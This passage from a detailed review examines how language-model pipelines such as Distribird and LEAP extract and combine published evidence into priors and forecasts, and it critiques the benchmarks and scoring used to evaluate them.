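These percentages depend heavily on the checker. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) applied several checkers to the same answers. The most lenient flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, while a strict one flagged 14 to 18%. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations, since they accepted only a quarter of those known to be sound. Some of Google's 52.9% may also be false alarms.

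*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two checkers to audit Reddit Answers, which answers questions from comments on Reddit. One checker flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, while 8.7% were flagged by both. Finance was the worst subject for both checkers, at 37.5% and 13.5%. That shared ranking is probably more reliable than either rate, and it is worrying for anyone who collects figures this way.

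Asking for word-for-word quotations, as some pipelines for company filings do, helps but does not settle the matter. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) considered only clinical claims that came with at least one exact quotation. A language model then judged, by a strict and a lenient standard, whether the quotations supported the claim:

| Model | Lenient, all claims | Strict, all claims | Strict, claims under 25 words | Strict, claims of 35 words or more |
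|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.4% | 36.2% | 44.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.8% | 79.0% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 62.4% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

The quotations were nearly always relevant, but often did not cover the whole claim. Two of the three models did much worse on long claims. A sentence with a figure usually also gives a unit, a year, a place and a definition, and the quotation has to support all of them. It is therefore sensible to give each figure its own sentence and source. Some software, such as Distribird, a tool for estimating parameters from the literature, goes further by recording where each value came from and refusing requests that have no basis.

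### A report that disclosed how it used AI

Newfoundland and Labrador responded to its scandal by requiring companies that bid for government work to declare every intended use of AI, and the province may audit those uses (Brake, 2026, *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*).

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is an example of open disclosure. It reviews forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues state near the beginning that three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did most of the drafting. Human researchers directed and reviewed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

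Readers of this report know from the start to watch for invented references, and they know who took responsibility for checking, but that statement doesn't give the number of errors the checkers found or missed. Deloitte's staff had also reviewed what their models produced. A record for each reference would be more useful, like DEWR's table but with the supporting passage and the kind of figure added, as in the grid planner's form.

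The kind of figure matters here because the report is full of other people's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues offer a framework for interpreting forecasts, but they endorse none of them and don't tell policymakers which options to choose. They also warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. A pipeline could easily lose this context. Asked when machines will outperform people at every task, it might return "2047, according to RAND". But 2047 is the median answer in another group's survey of experts, and the survey's median for the full automation of labour is 2116. RAND's summary cites the survey as a 2025 publication and calls it the most recent large one, but a footnote shows that the answers date from 2023. A record with only the publication year would make the forecast look two years more recent than it is.

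## Estimating a model parameter from the literature: Distribird

Some numbers in a forecast appear in many documents, with a slightly different value in each. An epidemiologist modeling an outbreak, for example, needs the incubation period (the time between infection and first symptoms), which dozens of studies have estimated. *Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, August 2026) presents free software of the same name that finds such studies, extracts their values and turns them into a prior distribution. The software lists the papers behind each prior, so readers can check for false citations like those Deloitte gave two governments.

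Distribird is intended for people who work with process-based models, which are equations that imitate a physical or biological system, such as a growing crop or a spreading disease. Scientists can't measure some of the constants in these equations directly, so they calibrate the model by adjusting the constants until its output matches their observations. In Bayesian calibration, they start with a prior for each constant, which the observations then narrow or shift. Building good priors for twenty constants can take days of reading. Many researchers instead use a uniform prior, which treats every value in a range as equally likely and so ignores what has already been published.

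A prior built from published studies estimates a parameter as it is now, or as it was when researchers measured it, so it is not a forecast. If a new variant of a virus had a shorter incubation period, even a perfect summary of today's papers would give the wrong value for that variant. The prior becomes part of a forecast only when somebody runs the calibrated model forward, which assumes that the parameter will stay the same.

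### From a request to a list of values

The user enters the parameter's name, a plain description, its unit, the field of application and, if known, its lower and upper limits. In one example from Süli and colleagues, the parameter is the highest temperature at which maize can photosynthesise, with limits of 30 and 50 °C. The software returns a bell curve centred on 40.5 °C with a standard deviation of 3.2 °C, cut off at the limits, and a "high" confidence label.

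A language model first expands the description with related terms and reports whether it recognises the parameter. It then judges how specific the request is, which determines how narrowly the search starts, and writes the queries. The software sends these to Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two indexes of scientific papers, and keeps only open-access papers because it needs the full text. The model scores each paper for relevance. If at least two papers score high, the software follows their citations to find others.

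Values for a prior rarely appear in abstracts, so the software fetches the full text and converts it to a format that keeps each table's row and column labels. Losing these labels caused many of the errors with company filings. The model reads the whole paper, in overlapping parts if the paper is long, and records each value with the text around it.

Three loops deal with thin evidence:

- If the search found papers but no values, the model rewrites the queries to look for experiments and calibration studies, up to twice.
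- If fewer than two values come from papers of high or medium relevance, the software widens the search, also up to twice, and keeps the papers it already has.
- If the values disagree widely and none is high-confidence, the model searches the web once for evidence that confirms or contradicts them.

Süli and colleagues did not test how accurately the models extract values. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), which compared five other models with experts' records from reviews of Ebola, Lassa, SARS and Zika. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's entries that were right with the share of the experts' entries that it found, and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.72 at detecting that a paper contained a parameter, but no model reached 0.60 on the parameter's details.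 Those details include the population and the uncertainty as well as the number, so the scores don't measure how often the number alone was wrong.

A correctly extracted value may also be another model's output, and so depend on that model's assumptions. *EpiLens* (Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti, 2026) used a language model to classify the papers behind published estimates for several diseases. It labelled 53% of the papers behind reproduction numbers (how many people each case infects) as model-based, compared with 15% for fatality risks. Hand labelling gave 62% and 24%.

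Calibrating with a Distribird prior also risks counting the same data twice. Distribird gives more weight to papers whose setting matches the request, and an earlier analysis of the user's own calibration data would match best. Those observations would then shape both the prior and the calibration, and the result would look more certain than it is. One of the test cases uses the Hudson's Bay Company's records of lynx and hare pelts, which ecologists have been analysing for decades. Süli and colleagues describe no step for removing earlier analyses of the user's data.

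### From the values to a prior

How the software fits the prior depends on how many usable values it has:

| Values found | How the software sets the distribution | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more | Fits up to five standard shapes and keeps the one that fits best | High |
| Two to four | Bell curve with the mean of the values and 1.5 times their standard deviation | Medium |
| One | Bell curve centred on the value, with the paper's own uncertainty as its standard deviation, or half the value if the paper gives none | Low |
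| None | Wide bell curve centred on the midpoint of the user's limits, with a quarter of the range as its standard deviation | None |

With five or more values, the software chooses the shape with the lowest Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 log L, where k is the number of adjustable quantities in the shape and L is the likelihood of the values under the fitted curve. All the candidate shapes have two adjustable quantities, so in practice the software chooses the one with the highest likelihood.

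Suppose that three equally weighted studies put an incubation period at 4.8, 5.2 and 6.0 days:

mean = (4.8 + 5.2 + 6.0) / 3 = 5.33 days

standard deviation = √[(0.53² + 0.13² + 0.67²) / 2] = 0.61 days

widened standard deviation = 1.5 × 0.61 = 0.92 days

This prior puts about 90% of its probability between 3.8 and 6.8 days. The widening allows for the small number of studies, but it is a rule of thumb. The textbook 90% interval for the next study's result, given these three, runs from 3.3 to 7.4 days. With only two values, the textbook interval would be about three times as wide as Distribird's. (A further rule keeps the standard deviation above 5% of the mean and 5% of the allowed range, in case a few studies happen to agree closely.)

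The weights are rarely equal. The model rates each paper's relevance again after reading it in full, and its value counts 1.0 if the rating is high, 0.6 if it is medium and 0.25 if it is low. If the 6.0 came from a paper of medium relevance, the mean would fall to 5.23 days. The software drops low-rated values when at least two others are rated high or medium. It also multiplies each weight by the square root of the study's sample size, if the paper gives one, so a study of 400 patients counts twice as much as an equally relevant study of 100.

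The confidence label depends on the number of values and the relevance of their sources, but not on the number of separate studies that supplied them. For COVID-19's incubation period, one model kept 85 values from 43 papers. A single paper that reports five age groups could supply five values.

The confidence label can also conflict with the width of the prior. The test included the damping ratio of a bridge, which describes how quickly its vibrations die away. Using Mistral Small 4, Distribird found one value and returned a prior centred on 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Using Gemma 4, it found 16 values, and the standard deviation was 0.013. The first prior was narrower, even though it was labelled "low" confidence. When Distribird finds only one value, it uses the source paper's margin of error, which may not measure how much bridges differ from one another.

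### The test against a single prompt

Süli and colleagues tested Distribird on 24 parameters from ten fields, including hydrology, astrophysics and economics. They ran it with three models on their own hardware. For comparison, they asked the same models for a prior in a single prompt, with no search. They scored each prior with this formula:

accuracy = 1 − |prior mode − data optimum| / range

The prior mode is the value that the prior makes most likely. The data optimum is the value that best fits the observations, and the range is the distance between the parameter's limits. The authors also reported averages without seven parameters that they considered unfair:

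| Model | Distribird, all 24 | Single prompt, all 24 | Distribird, 17 "fair" | Single prompt, 17 "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 67% | 62% | 83% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68% | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 66% | 67% | 83% | 84% |

The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Single prompts to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 84% on the 17 parameters.

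Reading the literature used about a million tokens per parameter, in 74 to 81 calls to the model, and took 20 to 40 minutes. The Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, took 4.7 million tokens and 96 minutes. These times are longer than the "defensible prior in seconds" advertised on the software's download page, PyPI's *Literature-informed Prior distributions for Bayesian model calibration*.

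The apparent exception is Mistral's seven-point gain, most of which comes from one parameter, the growth rate of a moose population. The single prompt returned a confident prior that lay mostly outside the allowed limits and scored 0%. Distribird found no usable literature and scored 93% by falling back on the midpoint of the range, so the papers contributed nothing to its gain there. Without that parameter, the averages are 83% and 81%.

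The strongest evidence for reading the papers comes from estimating saturated hydraulic conductivity, the speed at which water moves through soaked soil. The single prompts defaulted to the midpoint and scored 50%. With Gemma, Distribird found 69 papers, kept nine values and scored 91%. It found only two values with Mistral, scoring 54%, and five with Qwen, scoring 56%.

Süli and colleagues accept that the pipeline is no more accurate than a single prompt, and they call the prompt the better choice for informal use. They say equal scores are expected because the models learned from the same published literature that the pipeline reads. They argue for Distribird on the grounds that a scientist has to be able to defend a prior. A reviewer can open the nine papers on hydraulic conductivity, check each value and throw out a bad one, which is impossible with a prior taken directly from a model.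 The pipeline also runs on the researcher's own computer and credits the people who made the measurements.

This is a reasonable defence, and the earlier cases support it. But provenance doesn't make the first answer any better, and it helps only if somebody follows the links, which few people will do for 85 values from 43 papers.

### What the score leaves out

Süli and colleagues write that the search mainly affects a prior's width and the evidence behind it, rather than its centre. Their accuracy formula scores only the position of the peak, so the test didn't measure the width, where reading might have helped most.

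The omission matters in practice. For field capacity, the amount of water that soil can hold against gravity, Distribird with Qwen returned a prior centred on 109 with a standard deviation of 27.5. The data optimum was 325, nearly eight standard deviations away. Calibrating with that prior would pull the model strongly towards a wrong value, yet the prior scored 61%.

The formula also makes high scores easy to get. A prior centred on the midpoint of the range always scores at least 50%, and if the optima were spread evenly across their ranges, always answering with the midpoint would average 75%. A score of 83% is only modestly better than that. When the range is wide, even a large relative error can barely lower the score. For one drug's clearance rate (how fast the body removes it), Mistral's prior peaked at less than a third of the data optimum but still scored 99%.

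One comparison in the Distribird paper depends on the whole shape of the prior. It compares effective sample size, the number of independent draws that a calibration run's output is worth, with the result from a flat prior. Distribird's priors improved effective sample size for 46 to 54% of the parameters, and the single prompt's priors improved it for about 62%. That is weak support for the claim that both kinds of prior help far more often than they hurt.

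The seven excluded parameters all had a data optimum at least 85% of the way from the lower to the upper limit. Süli and colleagues argue that no prior based on published values could reach such optima. They blame synthetic data, although they describe the datasets elsewhere as real. For one of the seven, COVID-19's incubation period, the best fit to the case counts was 14 days, while Distribird's priors peaked between 4.3 and 4.6 days and scored 25 to 28%.

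The priors are much more believable than the optimum here, so leaving the parameter out is fair. But if a fit can be this far from reality, the optima of the other 17 may also be unreliable. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary too. It doesn't apply to optima near the lower limit, and it keeps an elk population's carrying capacity, whose optimum lies about 83% of the way up its range. The exclusions raised the averages of both methods by about 15 points, so they hardly affect the comparison between them.

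The lack of a significant difference does not show that the methods are equally good. The test compared the two sets of scores without pairing them by parameter, so it could easily miss a small but consistent gain, though it would probably have detected a large one.

### Requests with no empirical basis

The literature can't supply a prior for a quantity that nobody has measured. Distribird therefore classifies every request as valid, suspicious, likely invalid or unknown. If the language model doesn't recognise the parameter's name, the software skips the search and marks the request likely invalid. Otherwise it classifies the request at the end, based on the number of papers and values it found.

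Distribird was tested on five baseless requests. Two were made-up names, such as "mumblesnort_factor", and three were internal settings of scientific software. Distribird flagged all five with each of the three models and correctly accepted a real plant trait included as a control. The three cloud models were also tested with the single prompt. They produced confident priors in 11 of 30 cases and never warned that the parameter might not be real.

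That comparison favours Distribird, because for this test Süli and colleagues removed the single prompt's instruction to return a wide distribution, marked as uninformative, if the model had no useful knowledge. Even without that instruction, the models gave uninformative priors in the other 19 cases. With it, the figure of 11 might well have been lower.

Distribird's flags are also weaker than refusals. Of its 15 verdicts on baseless requests, eight were "likely invalid" and seven were "suspicious", a label that only marks a prior for review. It also called 29% of its results for the 24 real parameters suspicious, mostly where it had found few values. From that label, a user can't tell whether a request is about a poorly studied animal or a software setting. Still, a warning is better than a confident distribution for something that doesn't exist, and Distribird dealt with the made-up names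 in at most a few minutes.

### How wide a model's own priors should be

Since a single prompt places the centre about as well, the choice between the methods depends partly on whether a model's stated uncertainty is reliable, and mostly it isn't. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for priors on the factors that affect heart disease and concrete strength. The models got the direction of every effect right. Each proposed a narrower and a wider set of priors, and for heart disease all three assigned more confidence to the narrower set.

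Süli and colleagues say their score follows this study, but Riegler and colleagues used a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is higher when a prior gives little probability to the values that the data support or is needlessly wide, so lower is better. For heart disease, Claude's narrower priors averaged 2.15 and its wider ones 1.07, while Gemini's averaged 4.04 and 1.55. ChatGPT's wider priors were so vague that they did worse than its narrower ones. For concrete, Claude's and Gemini's narrower priors did better, so telling a model to be more cautious does not always help. The mismatch between the priors and the heart disease data may be partly due to the sample, since 46% of the patients had the disease, far more than in the general population.

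In a larger test, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 health, personality and job-market statistics with 95% intervals. The models were overconfident, and their intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The researchers then used some of the questions to measure how much wider the intervals needed to be, and widened those for the remaining questions accordingly, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. This correction requires a set of similar questions with known answers.

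In a small side experiment, giving four models web search made them less accurate overall. Gemini Pro's median error rose by 77% and Claude Sonnet's by 140%. The questions asked for statistics that no source had published, so the models probably found related figures that misled them. Distribird's parameters do appear in print, so its task suits search better.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's prior was about as informative as five observations drawn from the real population. Even an imperfect prior can therefore help when there are only ten observations, but it adds almost nothing when there are a thousand.

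Claims of larger gains should be read with caution. In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) argue that model-written priors could allow smaller clinical trials. They predicted side effects in a prostate cancer trial and report that all of their model-written priors beat a standard one, but in their results table five of the twelve versions beat it, one tied and six did worse. The best version's advantage was smaller than the variation between splits of the data.

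Asking several models and averaging their answers doesn't fix the problem, because the models can make nearly the same errors. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) had a Claude and a Gemini model propose the effects of different factors on outcomes such as house prices. The two models' errors had correlations above 0.9, and averaging 20 answers from one model was no more accurate than using one. Treating such answers as independent expert opinions therefore gives a prior that is far too narrow. Compared with the best standard method, the models' priors clearly helped on one of four main benchmarks, helped marginally on two and increased the average error on the fourth. The clear improvement was on New York housing data from after the models' knowledge cutoff, so memorised answers can't explain it.

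Zou and Liu recommend taking only the prior's centre from the language model and letting the observations set its width. When the centre was wrong, this did a quarter as much damage as a standard prior of fixed width. But the method needs observations of the quantity being forecast, and a forecaster has none yet for 2027.

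## Combining evidence one document at a time: LEAP

For 2027, a forecaster may instead have a dozen documents that bear on the question, such as an agency's projection, last year's total and a news story about cancelled construction. Most forecasting systems put all of them into one prompt and ask a language model for the answer. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested a system called Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting, which shows the model one document at a time and asks what that document implies about the quantity. A fixed formula then combines the answers with a prior.

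With such a system, the grid planner could delete a document, rerun the formula and see how much the forecast changes. Chen and colleagues also claim that reading each document separately makes the forecasts more accurate and better calibrated.

### The formula

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability distribution when new evidence arrives:

P(θ | documents) ∝ P(θ) × P(document 1 | θ) × P(document 2 | θ) × …

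Here θ is the unknown quantity, P(θ) is its prior and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each further term is a *likelihood*, the probability of seeing that document if θ had a particular value. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution of θ given the documents. Multiplying the terms is valid only if the documents' errors are unrelated.

The rule is simpler for yes-or-no events. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that starts with the odds of an event and multiplies them by one ratio for each piece of evidence. If the odds are 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) and a report is three times as likely to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't, the new odds are 3 to 4, or 43%.

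For quantities, LEAP uses normal distributions, or bell curves. It weights each value by one over its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, so a value with half the standard deviation counts four times as much:

new mean = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂² + …) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

new variance = 1 / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

The prior has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the other means and standard deviations come from the documents. Suppose the prior is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and two documents give estimates of 120 and 118, each with the same standard deviation. The weights are equal, so the new mean is (100 + 120 + 118) / 3 = 112.7, and the new standard deviation is 10 / √3 = 5.8. If both documents quote one report and the software keeps only the first, the mean is 110 and the standard deviation is 7.1. Counting the report twice pulls the forecast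 further from the prior and makes it look more certain.

The formula calculates the new standard deviation from the input widths alone, ignoring whether the documents agree. If the second document had given 80, the mean would be 100 and the standard deviation would still be 5.8, even though two sources that differ by 40 should make us less sure.

### From a document to a likelihood

The model extracts the value that a document reports or implies for the target. It also labels the document, for example by source quality and whether it measures the target directly. A fixed table converts the labels into a standard deviation, which starts at 8% of the extracted value for a direct figure, 18% for a related signal and 45% for background material. Multipliers for factors such as source quality and age then adjust the percentage, within limits of 3% and 125%.

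This keeps the model's own uncertainty estimates out of the calculation, which is sensible because models' intervals tend to be too narrow. But Chen and colleagues chose the percentages themselves instead of estimating them from the past errors of similar documents, and they use the same table for tomorrow's share price and for electricity use in three years. The penalty for a wrong definition is also mild. Changing the label from an exact match to a partial one widens the standard deviation by about a sixth, so the planner's ministry figure, which leaves out companies' own server rooms, could keep about three quarters of its weight. Widening the standard deviation further would not remove the bias from that omission.

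The formula is also harder to apply to a growing quantity, because it treats each value as an estimate of the target itself. A document that gives 14 TWh for 2024 is useful only if the model projects that figure forward to 2027 while reading it, so the model is again doing part of the forecasting.

One of LEAP's two safeguards against bad readings is to have the model read the same document up to ten times. For quantities, the spread of its answers adds to the standard deviation. For multiple-choice questions, disagreement among the answers reduces the document's influence. This catches unstable readings, but a model that makes the same mistake every time, such as taking the nine-month column, will look reliable.

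The other safeguard drops any value more than four standard deviations from the prior. It applies only when the prior comes from data, such as recent prices. If there is no reliable history, the model proposes a prior from memory before seeing any documents, and the rule is off because that prior is too weak a reference. (Distribird, by contrast, fits its priors to published values.)

Chen and colleagues work through a forecast of the highest price that Apple's shares would reach on 23 January 2026. The prior, based on the latest seven daily highs, had a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. One document gave an analyst's target price of $190, which is a different quantity. The software dropped it because it was eight standard deviations from the mean. The rule should also catch most unit errors, but it will miss figures that are only slightly wrong, such as last year's value,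 and it can reject accurate news. If Apple had fallen by more than 12% overnight, the rule would have rejected every accurate report of the new price.

LEAP's final forecast was $250.16, with a standard deviation of $5.70. The model's forecast from a single prompt was $249.00, with an 80% range of $245.50 to $253.50. The true figure was $249.41. The single prompt was closer, and its 80% range was a little over half as wide as LEAP's, but one case isn't enough to show which method is better.

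The record of the calculation does reveal a flaw. One of the documents LEAP kept was the previous daily high, $250.74, which is exactly the prior's mean. The prior was built from the latest daily highs, so the formula almost certainly counted the same price twice. Removing that document would move the forecast by only 15 cents, but it would raise the standard deviation to $6.40. (The prior's standard deviation is also exactly 3% of its mean, which looks more like a preset minimum than an estimate from seven prices.)

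### Documents that share a source

LEAP tries to prevent double counting by having the model name each document's underlying source in a short key. Software puts the keys into a standard form and keeps one document per key. In a 60-question test, this cut the average number of documents per question from 5.12 to 4.37.

The keys match only if they contain the same words, apart from order, punctuation and filler. Each call sees one document, so two news stories about the IEA's 460 TWh figure might get different keys, one naming the agency and the year and the other naming the report's title, and both would count. The grouping also ignores the prior, which is how Apple's price was counted twice. A stricter version that kept one document per website was slightly better calibrated but less accurate overall, presumably because it also discarded independent reports.

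Statisticians also count the same evidence twice when they combine studies by hand. *Overstating the evidence* (Senn, 2009) gives examples from leading medical journals. One review of lung drugs included a trial on its own and again inside a pooled analysis that contained it. It also included both the preliminary and the final report of another trial. A review of antibiotics for ear infections apparently compared one group of 197 patients with two treatment groups and counted those patients each time, as if there had been two trials with 375 and 386 patients. Searching for more evidence makes such errors more likely, and Senn proposes publishing enough detail for others to check.

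Keeping one document per source is right when the others are copies. If two reports share some data but also contain their own, dropping one loses information. For sources whose errors are normal with equal variance and correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), there is an exact answer, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier statistical work:

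k sources are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones

Two documents with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.33 independent documents. In the example with 120 and 118, the forecast would be 110.9 with a standard deviation of 6.5, which is between the results for counting both documents and counting only one. The formula is easy to apply once ρ is known, but for two reports on data centres it isn't given.

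Shao and colleagues tested whether language models can do this weighing themselves. They generated yes-or-no puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact Bayesian answer in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles. Telling them to count each source once made their answers worse whenever a source's reports were not just copies of each other. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement within a source, so the same instruction helped it when dependence was strong and hurt it when dependence was weak.

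In a follow-up, the prompt described the dependence only in words, such as an ordered level, without the numbers. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles, and Sol in 435. A forecaster working from real reports has even less information, because nobody tells her the level. The strongest models can evidently do the arithmetic, so an outside formula helps them mainly if it comes with better information about which sources overlap.

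### Results against a single prompt

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 347 questions, using five models and running each test five times. For each question, a search agent collected documents once and both methods used them, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. The composite score below (higher is better) gives credit for right or nearly right answers of every type. The error score (lower is better) covers only questions about quantities.

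| Model | Composite, single prompt | Composite, LEAP | Error on quantities, single prompt | Error on quantities, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Grok-4.20-Fast | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

LEAP had the better composite score with all five models. Most of them are small and cheap, so the results are only weak evidence about the strongest models, which may gain less from having a formula combine the evidence.

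Chen and colleagues also applied LEAP to documents that four external agent systems (DeerFlow, Hermes, OpenClaw and MiroFlow) had collected. The composite score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 overall, and the error of the stated probabilities fell by about a third. Accuracy rose much less, from 37.2% to 41.9%, which is consistent with 32 and 36 correct answers out of 86. Here LEAP mainly made the model less confident when it was wrong.

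On a subset of 60 questions with GPT-5.4-mini, expected calibration error was 0.184 for the single prompt and 0.088 for LEAP. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer is right. It applies only to questions with a list of options, so the result does not cover the forecasts of quantities.

On the same subset, LEAP's lead grew with the time between collecting the documents and learning the answer. Its advantage on the composite score was 6.8 points at 7 days, 11.9 at 60 days, and between the two at 30 days. The trend is plausible, since evidence about a distant date is usually weaker and overconfidence lowers the score more. But each result is based on few questions. If the subset has the same mix as the full benchmark, only about 27 of its 60 questions are forecasts.

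### How much of the benchmark is forecasting

The appendix to *LEAP* shows that only 157 of its 347 questions come from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. As *ForeDreamer* (2026) explains, FutureX normally records predictions before the outcome exists, but Chen and colleagues ran a backtest, using questions that had already been resolved and limiting searches to earlier pages. The other 190 questions come from GAIA and BrowseComp, which test whether an agent can find facts. One asks which cathedral fits a set of clues about its age, damage and location. The single prompt gave a probability of 85% to the wrong cathedral, while LEAP gave 54% to the right one. This is useful evidence about weighing clues, but it doesn't test forecasting because the answer was already known.

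Of the 347 questions, 266 ask for one option from a list, 29 allow several, and 52 ask for a quantity. Some of those 52 may also be look-up questions, since the rules for converting GAIA questions allowed numerical answers. So at most 15% of the benchmark tests forecasting a quantity, which is what the grid planner needs.

The quantity scores are also hard to interpret. They use the *continuous ranked probability score*, which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome and equals the size of the miss when the forecast is a single number. Chen and colleagues divide this score by the size of the true value and cap the result at 1. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.54 with a single prompt, which for single-number forecasts would mean an average error of more than half the true value, even though the same model missed Apple's share price by 41 cents.

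Most likely, many answers hit the cap. If 28 of the 52 had scored 1 and the rest close to 0, the average would be 0.54. A unit mistake or an unusable answer could produce a score of 1. DeerFlow's single-prompt average was exactly 1.0000, so all of its answers must have hit the cap, which looks more like a formatting failure than poor forecasting.

LEAP would prevent many of these failures. A prior based on recent prices is already close to the answer for a question about tomorrow's price, and the four-standard-deviation rule discards extreme readings. This protection is useful, but it means that LEAP's score of 0.02 mostly reflects how rarely it fails badly, and a simple check on units and format might achieve much of the same benefit. That score is also the exception, since LEAP scored between 0.12 and 0.26 with the other four models. With DeepSeek, the two methods differed by 0.0016, far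 less than the usual variation between reruns.

### What the prior contributes

Chen and colleagues checked where the gain came from by adding and removing parts, again on the 60 questions with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Method | Composite score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.651 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt, given LEAP's prior | 0.674 | 0.151 |
| Same, averaging two answers | 0.674 | 0.147 |
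| Averaging probabilities instead of multiplying likelihoods | 0.681 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.643 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping sources | 0.709 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated sampling | 0.714 | 0.122 |
| LEAP | 0.728 | 0.088 |

Without its prior, LEAP did worse than the single prompt. Reading documents separately is therefore not enough, because the formula needs a sensible starting point when the evidence is thin or noisy. Giving the single prompt the same prior closed 30% of its gap with LEAP in the composite score and about a third of the gap in calibration. The rest of LEAP's advantage seems to come from how it handles the documents.

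LEAP's calibration advantage over a fair baseline depends on grouping documents that share a source. Without this grouping, its calibration error was 0.158, slightly worse than that of the single prompt with the prior. LEAP identifies shared sources by matching short keys.

The control with the same prior has no separate score for quantities. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for the planner, because a prior from past data should help most with quantities. The large gains on quantities could come mostly from the prior, which the single prompt never received.

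Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found independent evidence that models neglect their prior when they read new material. They measured how far an outside suggestion shifted the answers that models already favoured. On arithmetic problems, the models gave their prior only 20 to 65% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. On a set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it then adopted it 93 to 100% of the time. Putting the prior into a formula prevents a persuasive document from simply replacing it.

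### A test in which explicit Bayes lost

Murphy (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*. His system keeps a running summary that contains a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. In each of up to ten steps, the model searches, reads the results, rewrites the summary and decides what to do next. The system runs the whole process five times and averages the answers.

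Murphy calls this approximate Bayesian updating, but the model chooses each new probability itself. He backtested the system on 400 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. His score, the Brier Index, gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 to a perfect one. Removing the running summary lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing web search lowered it by 4.6. Collecting all the search results first and reasoning over them once, much like the baseline in *LEAP*, lowered it by 3.8.

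Murphy then replayed the same evidence through Bayes' rule for 80 of the questions. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. Software turned each pair of ratings into a likelihood ratio and added up the logarithms. The best version, which shrank each logarithm to 35% of its value, scored 65.73, compared with 70.38 for the model's own updating and 63.08 for the starting probability alone. He chose the 35% on the same 80 questions, so the score probably overstates how well the formula works.

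The details count against LEAP's central idea. When the rating model saw only the question and one batch of results, the score was 63.11, practically the same as ignoring the evidence. The formula did better when the model also saw a summary of the earlier results. A document may mean little until the reader knows what the others contain, and if it repeats them, its likelihood should be close to neutral.

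The comparison isn't quite fair to explicit Bayes. Murphy used Gemini Flash to rate the evidence but mostly used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro for the main system. His ratings of how typical a page looks are also cruder than LEAP's extracted values and support labels, and his version had no step for grouping pages that share a source. *LEAP* compared its formula with a model that reads everything once, which Murphy found to be a weaker method than his running summary. Nobody has tested LEAP against that running summary on the same documents. Murphy's questions also all have yes-or-no answers, so they don't show which method would forecast a quantity better.

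One of Murphy's cases shows what a model can miss when it reads documents separately. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of the five runs, the model's forecast stayed at 65% for several steps, then dropped to 28% at the end without any new evidence. The model had connected two earlier observations, that the site's page looked like an old static one and that its maps were images somebody had to edit by hand. The answer was no, and the five runs averaged 57%. LEAP would have judged those observations in separate calls, so it might have missed the connection. But it would have shown how much each observation moved the forecast, whereas the 37-point drop happened in a single step inside the model and cannot be divided among the documents.

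## Economic forecasts tested on years the model has already read about

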